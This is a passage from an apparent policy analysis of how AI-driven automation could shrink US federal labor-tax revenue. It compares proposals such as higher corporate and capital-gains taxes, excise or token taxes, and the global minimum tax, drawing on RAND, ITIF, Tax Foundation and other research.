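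Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures, which varied in how quickly automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how much tasks depend on one another. Since nobody knows which future will happen, Sytsma looked for policies that did well in many of them. Sytsma scored each policy on growth in income and inequality, how far it fell short of the best choice, and how often it reached a given goal.

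All the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation. The best approach to horizontal automation depended on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without government help. Sytsma suggests moderate limits on horizontal automation, particularly if the goal is to keep growth at least at its historical pace while managing inequality. The case for limits is weaker if the goal is much faster growth, because fewer combinations of policy and technology achieve that.

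This fits with the modest automation tax that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, but would be difficult to write into tax law. The same AI subscription might replace a paralegal at one law firm and an old search program at another. Expensing doesn't distinguish between these uses, and Sytsma calls for research on how to measure the difference in companies or industries. The modeling also scores policies by income and inequality, so it doesn't show how much federal revenue the limits would protect.

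### Higher corporate taxes

The 2017 tax law cut the corporate rate from 35 percent to 21 percent (National Association of Manufacturers, 2025). Price and Suresh's comparison with labor taxes implies a doubled rate of 42 percent, well above the old 35 percent.

The revenue from a higher corporate tax rate depends on AI prices. Based on fiscal 2025 receipts, each percentage point of the rate brings in about $21.5 billion a year. If AI displaced a tenth of workers and was sold at monopoly prices, profits could rise by about $1.5 trillion, and each point would raise about $15 billion more.

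With monopoly pricing and no new jobs, the government would lose about 1.3 percent of GDP, or $395 billion a year. Congress could replace that with a corporate tax rate of about 32 percent. With at-cost pricing and no new jobs, the loss would be 1.6 percent of GDP, and replacing it would take a rate of about 44 percent, even if existing profits held up. Price and Suresh expect cheap AI to reduce those profits, so the rate would have to be higher. These rough calculations are not RAND's, and they also assume that companies don't find new ways to avoid the tax.

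A higher corporate tax rate would do little to encourage hiring while companies can still expense machines. At 42 percent, the deduction for the $500,000 machine would be worth $210,000 instead of $105,000, and the net tax on the normal return would still be zero. The government would collect more from companies that earn economic rent, but a company choosing between a worker and a machine that earns only the normal return would have no new reason to choose the worker.

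### Moving intellectual property abroad

A company can transfer the rights to an AI model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, while its engineers and most of its customers stay in the United States. The subsidiary then collects the income from the model. The US taxes the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries at a reduced rate, generally 12.6 percent before credits for foreign taxes.

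On $1 billion of profit, the company would owe $210 million at the domestic rate but $126 million if the profit went to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, a saving of $84 million. The reduced rate is a fixed fraction of the domestic rate, so doubling the corporate rate would double the saving to $168 million.

Price and Suresh recommend ending such schemes. Wamhoff and colleagues point to bills by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders that would tax offshore profits more heavily when foreign governments tax them too lightly. These changes would raise the most revenue under monopoly pricing, because companies that sold AI at cost would have little extra profit to move.

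### Excise taxes

The federal government charges excise taxes on goods and services such as gasoline, alcohol, tobacco and air travel. Revenue from these taxes doesn't depend directly on wages or profits. If prices fall and people buy the same quantity, a tax of a fixed amount per gallon or per ticket raises the same revenue, while a tax set as a percentage of the price raises less.

Excise taxes are useful if companies sell AI at cost, but they start from a small base. They are only part of the federal budget's "other" revenue category, which totaled $183 billion in fiscal 2025. Replacing a loss of 1.6 percent of GDP would take about $490 billion a year. Raising excise taxes that much would also be hard on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income than richer ones do.

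Congress could instead put an excise tax on AI, such as a token tax. In theory this would serve RAND's two aims of slowing AI adoption and raising revenue, but the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that these aims conflict. If a company keeps its employees because of the tax, it pays no AI tax, although the government still collects labor taxes on their wages.

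### If a few AI companies earn windfall profits

Under current law, AI companies owe ordinary corporate tax on windfall profits. Corporations with average annual profits of more than $1 billion also face a 15 percent minimum tax, but they can still take accelerated deductions for equipment when they calculate it.

Price and Suresh raise the option of a special tax that could fall only on economic rent, if the government could separate that rent from the normal return. The tax could raise a lot of money under monopoly pricing and almost none under at-cost pricing.

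Price and Suresh also write that if regulators forced AI companies to lower their prices, customers would benefit but the government would collect less corporate tax, so new sources of revenue might become more necessary.

Under nationalization, the government would receive all of an AI company's profit instead of taxing part of it. But the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. If it paid full market value, it would be paying upfront for the company's expected profits, so the net gain to the budget would be much smaller than those profits.

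### Which taxes raise money in each scenario

The ratings below are rough judgments based on the calculations above and are not RAND's. They also cover changes to equipment deductions and the payroll tax that other researchers propose.

| Option | Monopoly pricing, new jobs | Monopoly pricing, no new jobs | At-cost pricing, new jobs | At-cost pricing, no new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher corporate rate | High | High | Low | Low |
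| Less profit shifting | High | High | Low | Low |
| Special tax on windfall profits | High | High | Almost none | Almost none |
| Higher excise taxes | Medium | Medium to low | Medium | Medium to low |
| Slower equipment deductions | Some, mostly early | Some, mostly early | Some, mostly early | Some, mostly early |
| Lower payroll tax | Costs money | Costs money | Costs money | Costs money |

Slower deductions raise most of their money early because they delay tax savings without canceling them. For the $500,000 machine, the government would collect $94,500 more in the first year and $94,500 less over the next nine, so it would gain only from having the money sooner. It would gain even if AI companies made no monopoly profits, because a company in a competitive market still has to earn the normal return on its servers.

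Taxes on profit work best with monopoly pricing and new jobs, but the government needs them least in that case, because revenue already rises by about 1.0 percent of GDP without any change in the law. The loss is largest with at-cost pricing and no new jobs, when higher taxes on profit bring in little. Of the taxes Price and Suresh name, only excise taxes would hold up reasonably well in that case.

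### Support for spending and incomes

If cheap AI caused deflation and the Federal Reserve or Congress acted to support spending, that would also protect federal revenue, because people would earn and spend more taxable dollars. Unlike a tax on AI profits, this would help most if AI were sold at cost.

Existing unemployment insurance replaces only part of a worker's pay and in most states lasts no more than 26 weeks, so it would not support people who never found another job.

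The cost of the income support that Price and Suresh suggest would depend mainly on who received it. Paying $1,000 a month to a tenth of the US workforce, about 17 million people, would cost about $204 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of GDP. Together with the lost revenue, this would increase the deficit by 2.0 to 2.3 percent of GDP. Paying the same amount to all of the country's roughly 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than 60 percent of federal revenue in fiscal 2025.

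## The case for leaving the tax base as it is

Some researchers see no need for measures like these because they don't expect labor income to fall far enough to endanger federal revenue. The most developed versions of this view come from ITIF and the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low tax rates and broad tax bases. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) calls the worry understandable and grants that governments could come under pressure if AI greatly reduced labor income, so the dispute is over how likely such a reduction is.

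### Why ITIF expects labor income to hold up

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long 2026), ITIF's main analysis of the question, argues that the tax base would erode only if the labor share fell substantially and kept falling for years. Long considers this very unlikely because most displaced workers will move to new occupations and industries, as they did after the arrival of industrial machinery, computers and the internet, and some will take jobs that AI creates.

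*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag 2026), also for ITIF, describes how those jobs would appear as automation lowers prices, people buy more, and companies hire to meet the demand. Ostertag puts the share of jobs at high risk of automation at 8 percent at most, but that estimate dates from 2017, well before today's AI systems.

The US labor market already handles a lot of turnover. In the Tax Foundation commentary *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresianu (2026) count roughly 63 million hires in 2025 and as many separations, which include quits, layoffs and retirements. If AI displaced a tenth of the workforce evenly over 15 years, about 1.1 million people a year would lose their jobs, less than 2 percent of those separations. However, a claims analyst displaced by AI may not be able to move to another insurer, as one who quits usually can, because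 the other insurers may have bought the same system.

### ITIF's calculation

Long also works out how far the labor share would have to fall before federal revenue shrank. Year 0 has the GDP of 2023 and a labor share of 57 percent, and the calculation rests on four assumptions:

- GDP keeps growing at its average rate for 2004 to 2024.
- If the labor share holds steady, revenue stays at its 2015–2024 average share of GDP.
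- The government takes 17 percent of labor income.
- Income that stops going to workers brings in no tax at all.

Long lowers the labor share one percentage point at a time until revenue drops below its Year 0 level. The revenue figures below for Years 2 and 10 extend the same growth rate and are not Long's.

| Year | Revenue if the labor share stays at 57% | Labor share that would push revenue below Year 0 |
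|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.7 trillion | – |
| 1 | $4.9 trillion | About 52% |
| 2 | $5.1 trillion | About 47% |
| 10 | $7.2 trillion | About 21% |

The labor share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year over 73 years, so a five-point drop in one year would be extraordinary. Even after such a drop, growth would bring revenue back above its old level in Year 2 unless the labor share kept falling. Long says a fall to 21 percent borders on implausible.

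Revenue rises by about $210 billion in Year 1 if the labor share holds steady. One point of the labor share is about $290 billion of income, and losing it reduces revenue by 17 percent of that, or $49 billion. The labor share would therefore have to fall by a little over four points to cancel the increase. Because Long uses whole-point steps, the increase is first canceled at five points.

Revenue in the calculation is also about 17 percent of GDP, so the two percentages cancel, and the fall needed is almost the same as the economy's growth rate. Long's figures imply growth of about 4.4 percent a year, which matches GDP growth before inflation. After inflation, the economy grows by about 2 percent a year, so a drop of about two points would be enough to reduce what the government's revenue can buy.

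The 17 percent tax rate is also open to question. Long's linked source, an OECD series, covers income tax on average pay and apparently leaves out payroll tax. Michel's Cato Institute commentary, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), supports the figure better, citing a Treasury estimate that income and payroll taxes together average 17 percent of labor income.

An average rate still understates the loss if AI displaces well-paid workers. Labor taxes took 30.5 percent of what the employer spent on the $200,000 analyst in the earlier example. At that rate, a drop in the labor share of less than 2.5 percentage points would be enough to cut revenue.

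By contrast, Long's assumption that the lost income goes untaxed overstates the revenue loss. Under monopoly pricing, much of that income would become profit, and the corporate tax takes about 15 percent of profits in practice. The government would then lose 30.5 cents on each dollar of the analyst's pay and recover 15, a net loss of 15.5 cents, close to Long's 17. Michel cites higher average rates on investment income, generally between the mid-20s and mid-30s, which include tax that investors pay. At those rates, the government would recover most or all of the loss.

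At-cost pricing is a more serious problem for the calculation. Long's result depends on growth in GDP measured in dollars, and falling prices would slow that growth.

### Revenue in dollars and as a share of GDP

Long asks whether revenue would fall below the previous year's level in dollars. For the budget, it is more useful to compare revenue with what the government would have collected if the labor share had held steady. The next table makes that comparison for Year 1 under Long's assumptions.

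| Fall in the labor share | Change in revenue from Year 0 | Loss compared with a steady labor share | Revenue as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$210 billion | None | 17.0% |
| 1 point | +$160 billion | $50 billion | 16.8% |
| 3 points | +$60 billion | $150 billion | 16.5% |
| 5 points | −$40 billion | $250 billion | 16.2% |

With a three-point fall, revenue still grows in dollars, so Long's test shows no erosion, but the government collects $150 billion less than it otherwise would.

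Spending keeps growing while revenue catches up, because Social Security benefits rise with prices, health costs grow, and the government pays interest on a larger debt. The government spent $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026. If that grew by 4.4 percent, in line with the economy, spending would rise by about $326 billion. With no growth in revenue, the deficit would increase from $2.0 trillion to about $2.3 trillion in one year.

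A rise in dollar revenue does not guarantee a smaller deficit. In fiscal 2026, revenue rose by about $165 billion. The deficit still grew by $217 billion, and federal debt passed $40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

A slow decline in the labor share would be the hardest to detect from dollar revenue. Suppose it fell by one point a year for ten years, from 57 to 47 percent. Dollar revenue would rise every year and end up almost 40 percent higher. But revenue would drop from 17.0 to 15.3 percent of GDP, a loss of more than $500 billion a year in the fiscal 2025 economy. That is slightly more than the loss in RAND's worst case, and the labor share would still be 26 points above the level Long finds implausible.

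### How steady the labor share has been

Whether a fall of one point a year is realistic depends on the period used for comparison. In the series Long uses, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, the labor share was 62.8 percent in 1950, 64.0 percent in 2001 and 56.8 percent in 2023. The whole net decline came after 2001, at about a third of a point a year. Long's average of 0.1 points a year is lower because it also covers the preceding half century, when the share rose slightly.

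Long is right that a five-point fall in one year has no precedent. The largest in the series was 1.8 points, in 2022.

More recent figures from a different measure show a faster decline. Workers received 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* shows that the share fell 1.8 percent over the year to that quarter and 1.6 percent over the year to the third quarter. Each decline is roughly one percentage point, about ten times Long's average.

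AI may have had little to do with the decline in workers' share of income. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. The decline has lasted only a year or two and may also reverse, as earlier ones did. Still, it weakens the argument that the labor share barely moves, and the government loses tax revenue whatever the cause.

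ITIF's partial reply is Ostertag's argument that the income labor lost went to housing and to self-employed people, while the share going to machinery and other productive capital did not rise. If so, a tax on AI computing would not address the cause of labor's loss. The argument explains less of the recent fall in labor's share, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts self-employed people's work in that share and leaves out the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Income that went to housing also does little for the budget, since homeowners owe no tax on the value of living in their own homes.

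Michel and the Tax Foundation prefer to measure labor's share of net income, which excludes production taxes and depreciation (the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and buildings). Michel finds this share near its long-run average of 69 percent, and Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, says it has stayed around 70 percent since 1940. This is good evidence that capital owners have not been taking a growing share of the income left for people to spend or save.

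A stable net labor share is weaker evidence that labor taxes will keep up with GDP. In an economy that produces $100, $15 might replace worn-out equipment and $7 might go to production taxes. If workers get 69 percent of the remaining $78, they receive about $54. If replacement costs rise to $18, perhaps because companies own more servers that wear out quickly, workers would get 69 percent of $75, or about $52. Their net share hasn't changed, but the income subject to labor taxes has fallen by two percent of GDP.

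Federal revenue may be the best historical support for ITIF's position. As a share of GDP, it was almost exactly at its 50-year average in 2025, even though the labor share had fallen about seven points between 2001 and 2023. Congress changed tax rates several times over those years, and pay grew fastest for high earners, who pay higher tax rates. That last trend would reverse if AI displaced mainly well-paid workers.

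### Would new taxes slow growth?

ITIF and the Tax Foundation also think acting too early would do harm. Long argues that higher taxes on capital income would reduce the return on AI infrastructure and equipment while China invests heavily in both. Companies would also have less money for research. American semiconductor companies, for example, spend about 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development.

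Muresianu asks readers to imagine a tax designed to slow railroads in the 19th century or inventory software in the 1980s. Muresianu also cites Federal Reserve research that traces part of the growing gap between American and European incomes since 2000 to Europe's lower investment in new technologies, and gives Japan's slow adoption of software as another example.

These examples show that slow adoption is costly, but not how much a particular tax would slow it. A token tax would make every use of AI more expensive. A higher corporate rate would discourage investment less as long as companies can expense equipment, because expensing removes the tax on the normal return. But the higher rate would still leave companies with less cash for research, so Long's second objection would still apply.

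Muresianu is cautious about how much growth to expect. CBO already projects productivity growth of 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year, and AI might only deliver that growth, which would leave the projected deficits in place. A tax that slowed AI adoption could also push growth below CBO's projections and make the deficits larger.

### What the Tax Foundation would do instead

The Tax Foundation bases its position partly on history. In the early Industrial Revolution, the federal government relied on tariffs and excise taxes because it was much easier to collect money at ports and distilleries than from every person and business. Technological change later made it possible to tax income and consumption broadly. Bunn and Muresianu conclude that a tax on tokens or computing power would reverse this move toward broader taxes.

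The history has exceptions. Congress began taxing gasoline in 1932 and taxed telephone calls for most of the 20th century. Neither tax raised nearly as much as the income tax, which fits the Tax Foundation's account. But the move to broad taxes was also a political choice. A federal income tax on the modern scale required a constitutional amendment in 1913, so history gives little reason to expect the tax base to adapt to AI unless Congress acts.

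Broad taxes are also easier to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the center-right think tank American Action Forum, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how a government would decide what counts as one robot or one token. The Tax Foundation sees a precedent in 1990s proposals for a "bit tax" on data sent over the internet.

Bunn and Muresianu argue that existing taxes will reach much of the wealth AI creates. Investors in AI companies will owe tax on their gains when they sell shares, and data centers pay property tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' tax burdens in 2025 partly because of its data centers. But property tax goes to local governments, so it wouldn't replace federal labor taxes.

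The Tax Foundation opposes taxes on AI but also wants to change the present tax base. Muresianu supports a VAT that would reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. Muresianu would also let companies fully deduct capital and labor costs, so that the corporate tax falls only on economic rent, and considers these reforms worthwhile regardless of AI's effects.

To help displaced workers, Muresianu would raise the tax code's cap on deductions for worker training and pay for it partly by ending tax credits that don't work. The cap is probably related to the $5,250 limit in the earlier bookkeeper example.

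Bunn and Muresianu oppose a special fund for people who lose their jobs to AI. The government tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Few eligible people received benefits, partly because it was difficult to show that trade had caused a particular layoff. AI layoffs raise the same difficulty, since many of the companies that announced them were in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

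They would improve ordinary unemployment insurance, which doesn't require workers to prove what caused a layoff. Employers pay for it through a tax whose rate depends on their layoff record, and Muresianu would reduce or end that link. A company might then be more willing to hire a former paralegal for a sales job, because its tax rate would no longer rise if the job didn't work out. But the change would also make it cheaper for the paralegal's previous employer to lay them off.

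## The case for taxing profits and investment income more

The Tax Foundation expects existing taxes to reach much of the wealth that AI creates. Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas Patel of the Tax Policy Center agree that Congress shouldn't single out AI, but they think the tax code reaches too little of this wealth. They want to tax capital income more effectively, whatever business it comes from. They argue that a tax on AI alone would raise too little to change the path of federal debt and might leave lawmakers thinking they had solved the problem.

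Others support higher capital taxes for different reasons. Wamhoff and colleagues at ITEP are concerned with inequality. They say Congress should at least strengthen personal and corporate income taxes, and they are also open to AI taxes or a public stake in AI companies. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, want wealthy investors to pay for job training, better unemployment insurance and payments to older workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. Dynan and colleagues, one of whom works at the Brookings Institution, are more neutral. They list higher capital taxes as one option among several and warn that they would reduce saving and investment.

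Supporters also differ on whom to tax. Third Way would raise taxes on shareholders, while Price and Suresh emphasize taxes on companies. Wamhoff and colleagues want both, with the corporate tax as a backup in case wealthy shareholders avoid theirs.

### What the government collects on $100 of profit

Suppose an AI company makes a taxable profit of $100 and pays $21 in corporate tax, leaving $79. Any further tax depends on who owns the shares and when they sell them. The calculations below use the top rate of 23.8 percent on dividends and long-term gains and an assumed annual return of 6 percent.

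| What happens to the $79 | Shareholder tax | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays it as a dividend to a top-bracket US investor | $18.80 | $39.80 |
| The company keeps it, and the investor sells the shares 20 years later | $18.80, worth about $5.90 today | About $26.90 |
| The company keeps it, and the investor dies owning the shares | None | $21 |
| The shares belong to a retirement account or a charity | Little or none | About $21 |
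| The company keeps it, and the shares belong to a foreign investor | Usually none | $21 |

Investors owe no tax on a gain until they sell, and the government charges no interest for the delay. Wamhoff and colleagues write that extremely wealthy people often arrange their affairs so that most of their annual income comes from gains they haven't cashed in. If they need money, they can borrow against their shares.

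The gain can also escape income tax completely. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Is Stepped-Up Basis on Capital Gains* describes a rule, called stepped-up basis, that taxes heirs as if they had bought an asset for its value when they inherited it. Suppose a founder's shares cost $1 million and are worth $101 million when the founder dies. If the heirs sell the next day, nobody pays income tax on the $100 million gain. If the founder had sold the shares, the tax would have been about $23.8 million. The estate tax can still apply to a fortune that large.

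Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) found that the share of US stock held in taxable accounts fell from 79 percent in 1965 to 27 percent in 2022, as foreign investors and tax-exempt funds came to own more. Even if a company paid out all its after-tax profit and every taxable shareholder owed the top rate, shareholder tax would average about $5 on each $100 of pre-tax profit. Adding the 21 percent federal corporate tax would bring the total to about $26.

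Shareholder taxes are unlikely to close the gap in the example of the $200,000 analyst, because that would take almost twice as much taxable stock. AI companies may differ from the average, because founders and employees own large stakes in some of them and will probably owe tax when they sell.

### An effective rate of 15 percent

Dynan and colleagues estimate what the tax rate on AI income would be if all the extra income went to capital owners in the richest fifth of households.

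| Type of income | Estimated tax rate |
|---|---|
| New investment that earns only the normal return | 10% |
| Profit above the normal return, and income from existing assets | 28% |
| An even mix of the two | 19% |
| The even mix, after an allowance for tax evasion | 15% |

The 10 percent is a rough average of CBO's rates for new investment, which are about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings. The 28 percent combines the corporate tax with a 9 percent tax on the profit left after it. To get the 9 percent, Dynan and colleagues start with the 25.9 percent average rate that the richest fifth of households pay and divide it by three, as a rough adjustment for delayed sales and stepped-up basis.

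The low rate has a large effect on the debt. CBO projects federal debt of 175 percent of GDP in 2056, up from 101 percent now. In this scenario, AI would reduce the 2056 figure by 49 percentage points. If the extra income were taxed at the 25.9 percent rate instead, the reduction would be 94 points, leaving debt below its current share of GDP. Gordon and Patel rely heavily on this comparison, but it assumes that a higher tax on capital would not slow growth.

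The even mix is also an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If all AI income were profit above the normal return, the rate before evasion would be 28 percent, slightly more than the richest fifth pay on average. On paper, the tax code therefore taxes monopoly profits from AI about as heavily as the other income of wealthy households. It taxes the normal return on servers much more lightly because of expensing. The 28 percent is probably somewhat high, since the calculation doesn't account for shares held in retirement accounts or by foreign investors.

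### How much the main reforms would raise

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Revenue Savings Options* gives revenue estimates for most of the reforms on the list. These estimates cover 2026 to 2035 and predate the 2025 tax law, so they are only approximate. The estimate for wage-like rates comes from Horwitz and Moller, who expect them to raise about $40 billion a year.

| Reform | Revenue over ten years |
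|---|---|
| Raise the corporate rate by one percentage point | $140 billion |
| Tax companies' foreign income at the full corporate rate | $345 billion |
| Raise rates on long-term gains and dividends by two points | $110 billion |
| Tax gains and dividends at wage-like rates, with a separate deduction | About $400 billion |
| Make heirs keep the original purchase price | $230 billion |
| Tax gains when the owner dies | $570 billion |

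CBO's December 2024 figures, as listed by the American Action Forum, are slightly lower, at $136 billion for raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point and $197 billion for keeping the original purchase price. Much of the difference comes from the later ten-year period that the committee's estimates cover.

Each percentage point added to the corporate tax rate would raise about $14 billion a year by this estimate. The earlier figure of $21.5 billion did not account for what companies would do to avoid a higher tax. At $14 billion a point, covering the revenue loss in RAND's worst case would require a corporate rate of about 56 percent instead of 44 percent.

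Horwitz and Moller would tax capital gains and dividends using brackets like those on wages, but give investment income its own standard deduction of $31,500 for a married couple. A couple with $100,000 in wages and $1 million in long-term gains would owe about $282,000 on the gains under the 2025 wage brackets, compared with about $169,000 under current rates. Neither figure includes the 3.8 percent surtax on investment income.

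Investors can respond to a higher rate on capital gains by not selling. Stepped-up basis encourages them to wait, because it eliminates the tax on those gains when they die. This is a good reason to combine higher rates on gains with a change to the inheritance rules, as Horwitz and Moller do.

**Gains at death.** Congress could end stepped-up basis in two ways. If heirs kept the original purchase price as their basis, the founder's heirs would owe tax on the $100 million gain when they sold the shares, possibly decades later. If death counted as a sale, the tax would be due right away, which helps explain why this option raises more than twice as much as the first.

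Exemptions can greatly reduce the revenue from taxing gains at death. The Biden administration's Treasury proposed taxing these gains and applying wage-like rates to the gains of people with very high incomes. It estimated that both changes together would raise about $214 billion over ten years, according to ACTEC, an association of trust and estate lawyers. That is much less than the committee's estimate for taxing gains at death alone, because the Treasury's plan exempted the first several million dollars of such gains.

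**Minimum taxes on the very rich.** The same administration proposed a minimum tax of 25 percent on the wealthiest people's total income, including gains on assets they hadn't sold. McBride's Tax Foundation study, *Can Tax Reform Solve the Debt Problem—or Just Slow It?*, cites an official estimate that taxing the unsold gains of people worth more than $100 million would raise about $60 billion a year at its peak. Senator Ron Wyden's narrower bill would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year. Owners of hard-to-value assets could wait to pay until they sold, but would then pay extra to offset the benefit of waiting.

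Supporters of higher capital taxes disagree on whether Congress needs to tax unsold gains. Dynan and colleagues quote the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who estimates that current taxes reach about 60 percent of the economic income of even the top 0.1 percent. Liscow would raise the top income tax and corporate rates and end stepped-up basis, which avoids untested constitutional questions and difficult valuations. Wamhoff and colleagues favor taxing unsold gains but acknowledge the legal and technical obstacles. Liscow's approach is easier to defend in court, but it would let a founder who never sells shares postpone the tax for life.

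Congress could raise the corporate rate to 28 percent, tax foreign income at the old 21 percent rate, tax capital gains at death and adopt Third Way's rates on investment income. Together, these changes would raise about $2.3 trillion over ten years, or roughly 0.6 percent of GDP, ignoring how they would affect one another. RAND's scenarios without new jobs show revenue losses of 1.3 to 1.6 percent of GDP. Under monopoly pricing, larger profits might increase the revenue from these changes by about 70 percent, but still only to about 1 percent of GDP.

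### Would capital leave or investment fall?

McBride mainly objects that revenue from these taxes would shrink over time. In the Tax Foundation's model, a 35 percent corporate rate raises 0.73 percent of GDP before the economy responds. As investment falls and companies avoid more tax, the gain drops to 0.45 percent of GDP in 2036 and 0.36 percent in 2056. The economy ends up more than 1.1 percent smaller. McBride adds that lower wages would shift part of the cost to people of modest means.

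Even in this model, the higher rate still raises money after 30 years. At the size of the economy in fiscal 2025, the gain would shrink from about $220 billion a year to $110 billion. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the corporate tax to replace labor taxes permanently.

The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about avoidance. Economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman expect Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed 5 percent annual tax on billionaires' wealth to raise $4.4 trillion over ten years, assuming that avoidance reduces the tax base by 10 percent. McBride reports that studies of actual wealth taxes in other countries suggest an average reduction of about 33 percent. The tax scholar Kyle Pomerleau, who allows for more avoidance than Saez and Zucman, expects the tax to raise $2.3 trillion.

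ITIF supports its warning about innovation with research by Mulligan and coauthors, which found that lower corporate taxes can make innovation more productive. Dynan and colleagues also note that raising capital taxes without international coordination would bring in less revenue and hurt growth more than in a closed economy.

Taxing shareholders instead of companies would avoid some of this, because an American investor can't move income abroad as easily as a multinational can move a patent. But taxable shareholders own only about a quarter of the stock, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. tax policy complicated by falling taxes on U.S. stocks*. The corporate tax also reaches profits that belong to foreigners and tax-exempt funds. For the same reason, Rosenthal and Mucciolo note, a large share of the benefit from tax cuts could go to foreign investors, at least at first.

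### Taxing rent without discouraging investment

The usual reply to the objection about investment is to tax only economic rent. The earlier example of a $1 million server room shows how a corporate tax can do that. For simplicity, suppose the server room never wears out, investors need a 6 percent return, and the corporate tax rate is 42 percent.

| | Return if it earns $60,000 a year | Return if it earns $200,000 a year |
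|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6% | 20% |
| 42% tax, full deduction in the first year | 6% | 20% |
| 42% tax, no deduction | 3.5% | 11.6% |

With a full deduction, the company saves $420,000 in tax at the start, so its own investment is $580,000. If the server room earns $60,000, the company keeps $34,800 after tax, a 6 percent return on its $580,000, so it would still build. Without the deduction, it would earn the same $34,800 on $1 million and would put its money elsewhere.

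A high corporate rate combined with expensing can raise money from economic rent without making ordinary investments unprofitable. Wamhoff and colleagues can't rely on this argument for their whole plan, because they also want to end expensing, which would discourage some investment.

Expensing separates rent from the normal return without anyone having to measure either, but the tax code does this imperfectly. It taxes the normal return on many buildings, including those that house servers, and subsidizes some investments through the interest deductions that Wamhoff and colleagues criticize.

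Losses are a further problem, especially for startups. Suppose ten startups spend $100 million each on new AI models. Nine fail, and the tenth brings in $1.1 billion. The successful company has gained $1 billion, but investors in all ten have made only $100 million on the $1 billion they put in. A 42 percent tax on the successful company's gain would take $420 million and leave the investors with a $320 million loss. If the government also refunded 42 percent of the failed companies' losses, the net tax would be $42 million and the investment would still be profitable. The United States gives no such refunds. It lets companies deduct losses from later profits, but this doesn't help a startup that fails and never has any.

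A special windfall tax would run into the same difficulty unless it allowed for failed investments. Gordon and Patel agree that a tax on a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it, but they think such windfalls are hard to capture and that significant revenue could be years away. Existing taxes can separate rent from the normal return fairly well for an established company that buys servers with its own money, but much less well for a startup with years of losses or a company that borrows heavily.

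Even under a perfect tax on rent, companies could still shift that rent abroad by transferring the rights to an AI model. Land and radio spectrum can't be moved this way. Such transfers are harder to prevent without cooperation between countries.

### The global minimum tax and US companies

A 2021 international agreement was supposed to provide that cooperation. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* describes the agreement's second part, Pillar Two, which seeks a tax of at least 15 percent on large multinationals in every country where they operate. If a subsidiary pays less, the parent company's home country can collect the difference under the income inclusion rule. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

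American companies are now largely exempt from both rules. On January 5, 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates the agreement, announced a "side-by-side" arrangement for groups with a US parent. The arrangement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout* reports that the US Treasury said American companies would remain subject only to US global minimum taxes.

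Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent won the other G7 countries' support for the exemption in June 2025 in exchange for persuading Republicans in Congress to drop a "revenge tax" from that year's tax bill, Transport Topics reported. US officials argued that American companies already faced minimum taxes at home, including the 15 percent corporate minimum.

Some countries still had to change their laws, which could take up to a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026). Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) notes that the European Union has confirmed that the arrangement applies under its rules. The arrangement doesn't cancel companies' obligations for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026).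 Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result flawed but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax.

The direct effect on US revenue is small, because foreign governments would have collected most of the money under the two rules. The indirect effect is probably more important. A strict 15 percent minimum tax abroad would have reduced what an American AI company could save by moving its profits there, making a higher US rate easier to enforce. Low-tax countries can still charge their own 15 percent minimum on American subsidiaries, but where they don't, the US rate of 12.6 percent on foreign profits may be all the company pays.

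Congress can raise the tax rate on foreign profits to the full 21 percent without anyone else's agreement, which would remove most of the reward for moving an AI model's profits abroad. But foreign competitors could still pay as little as 15 percent outside the United States. If Congress also doubled the corporate rate to 42 percent, the gap would grow from 6 percentage points to 27, and AI companies would have a strong reason to put their headquarters in another country.

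## The case for taxing AI directly or taking a public stake in it

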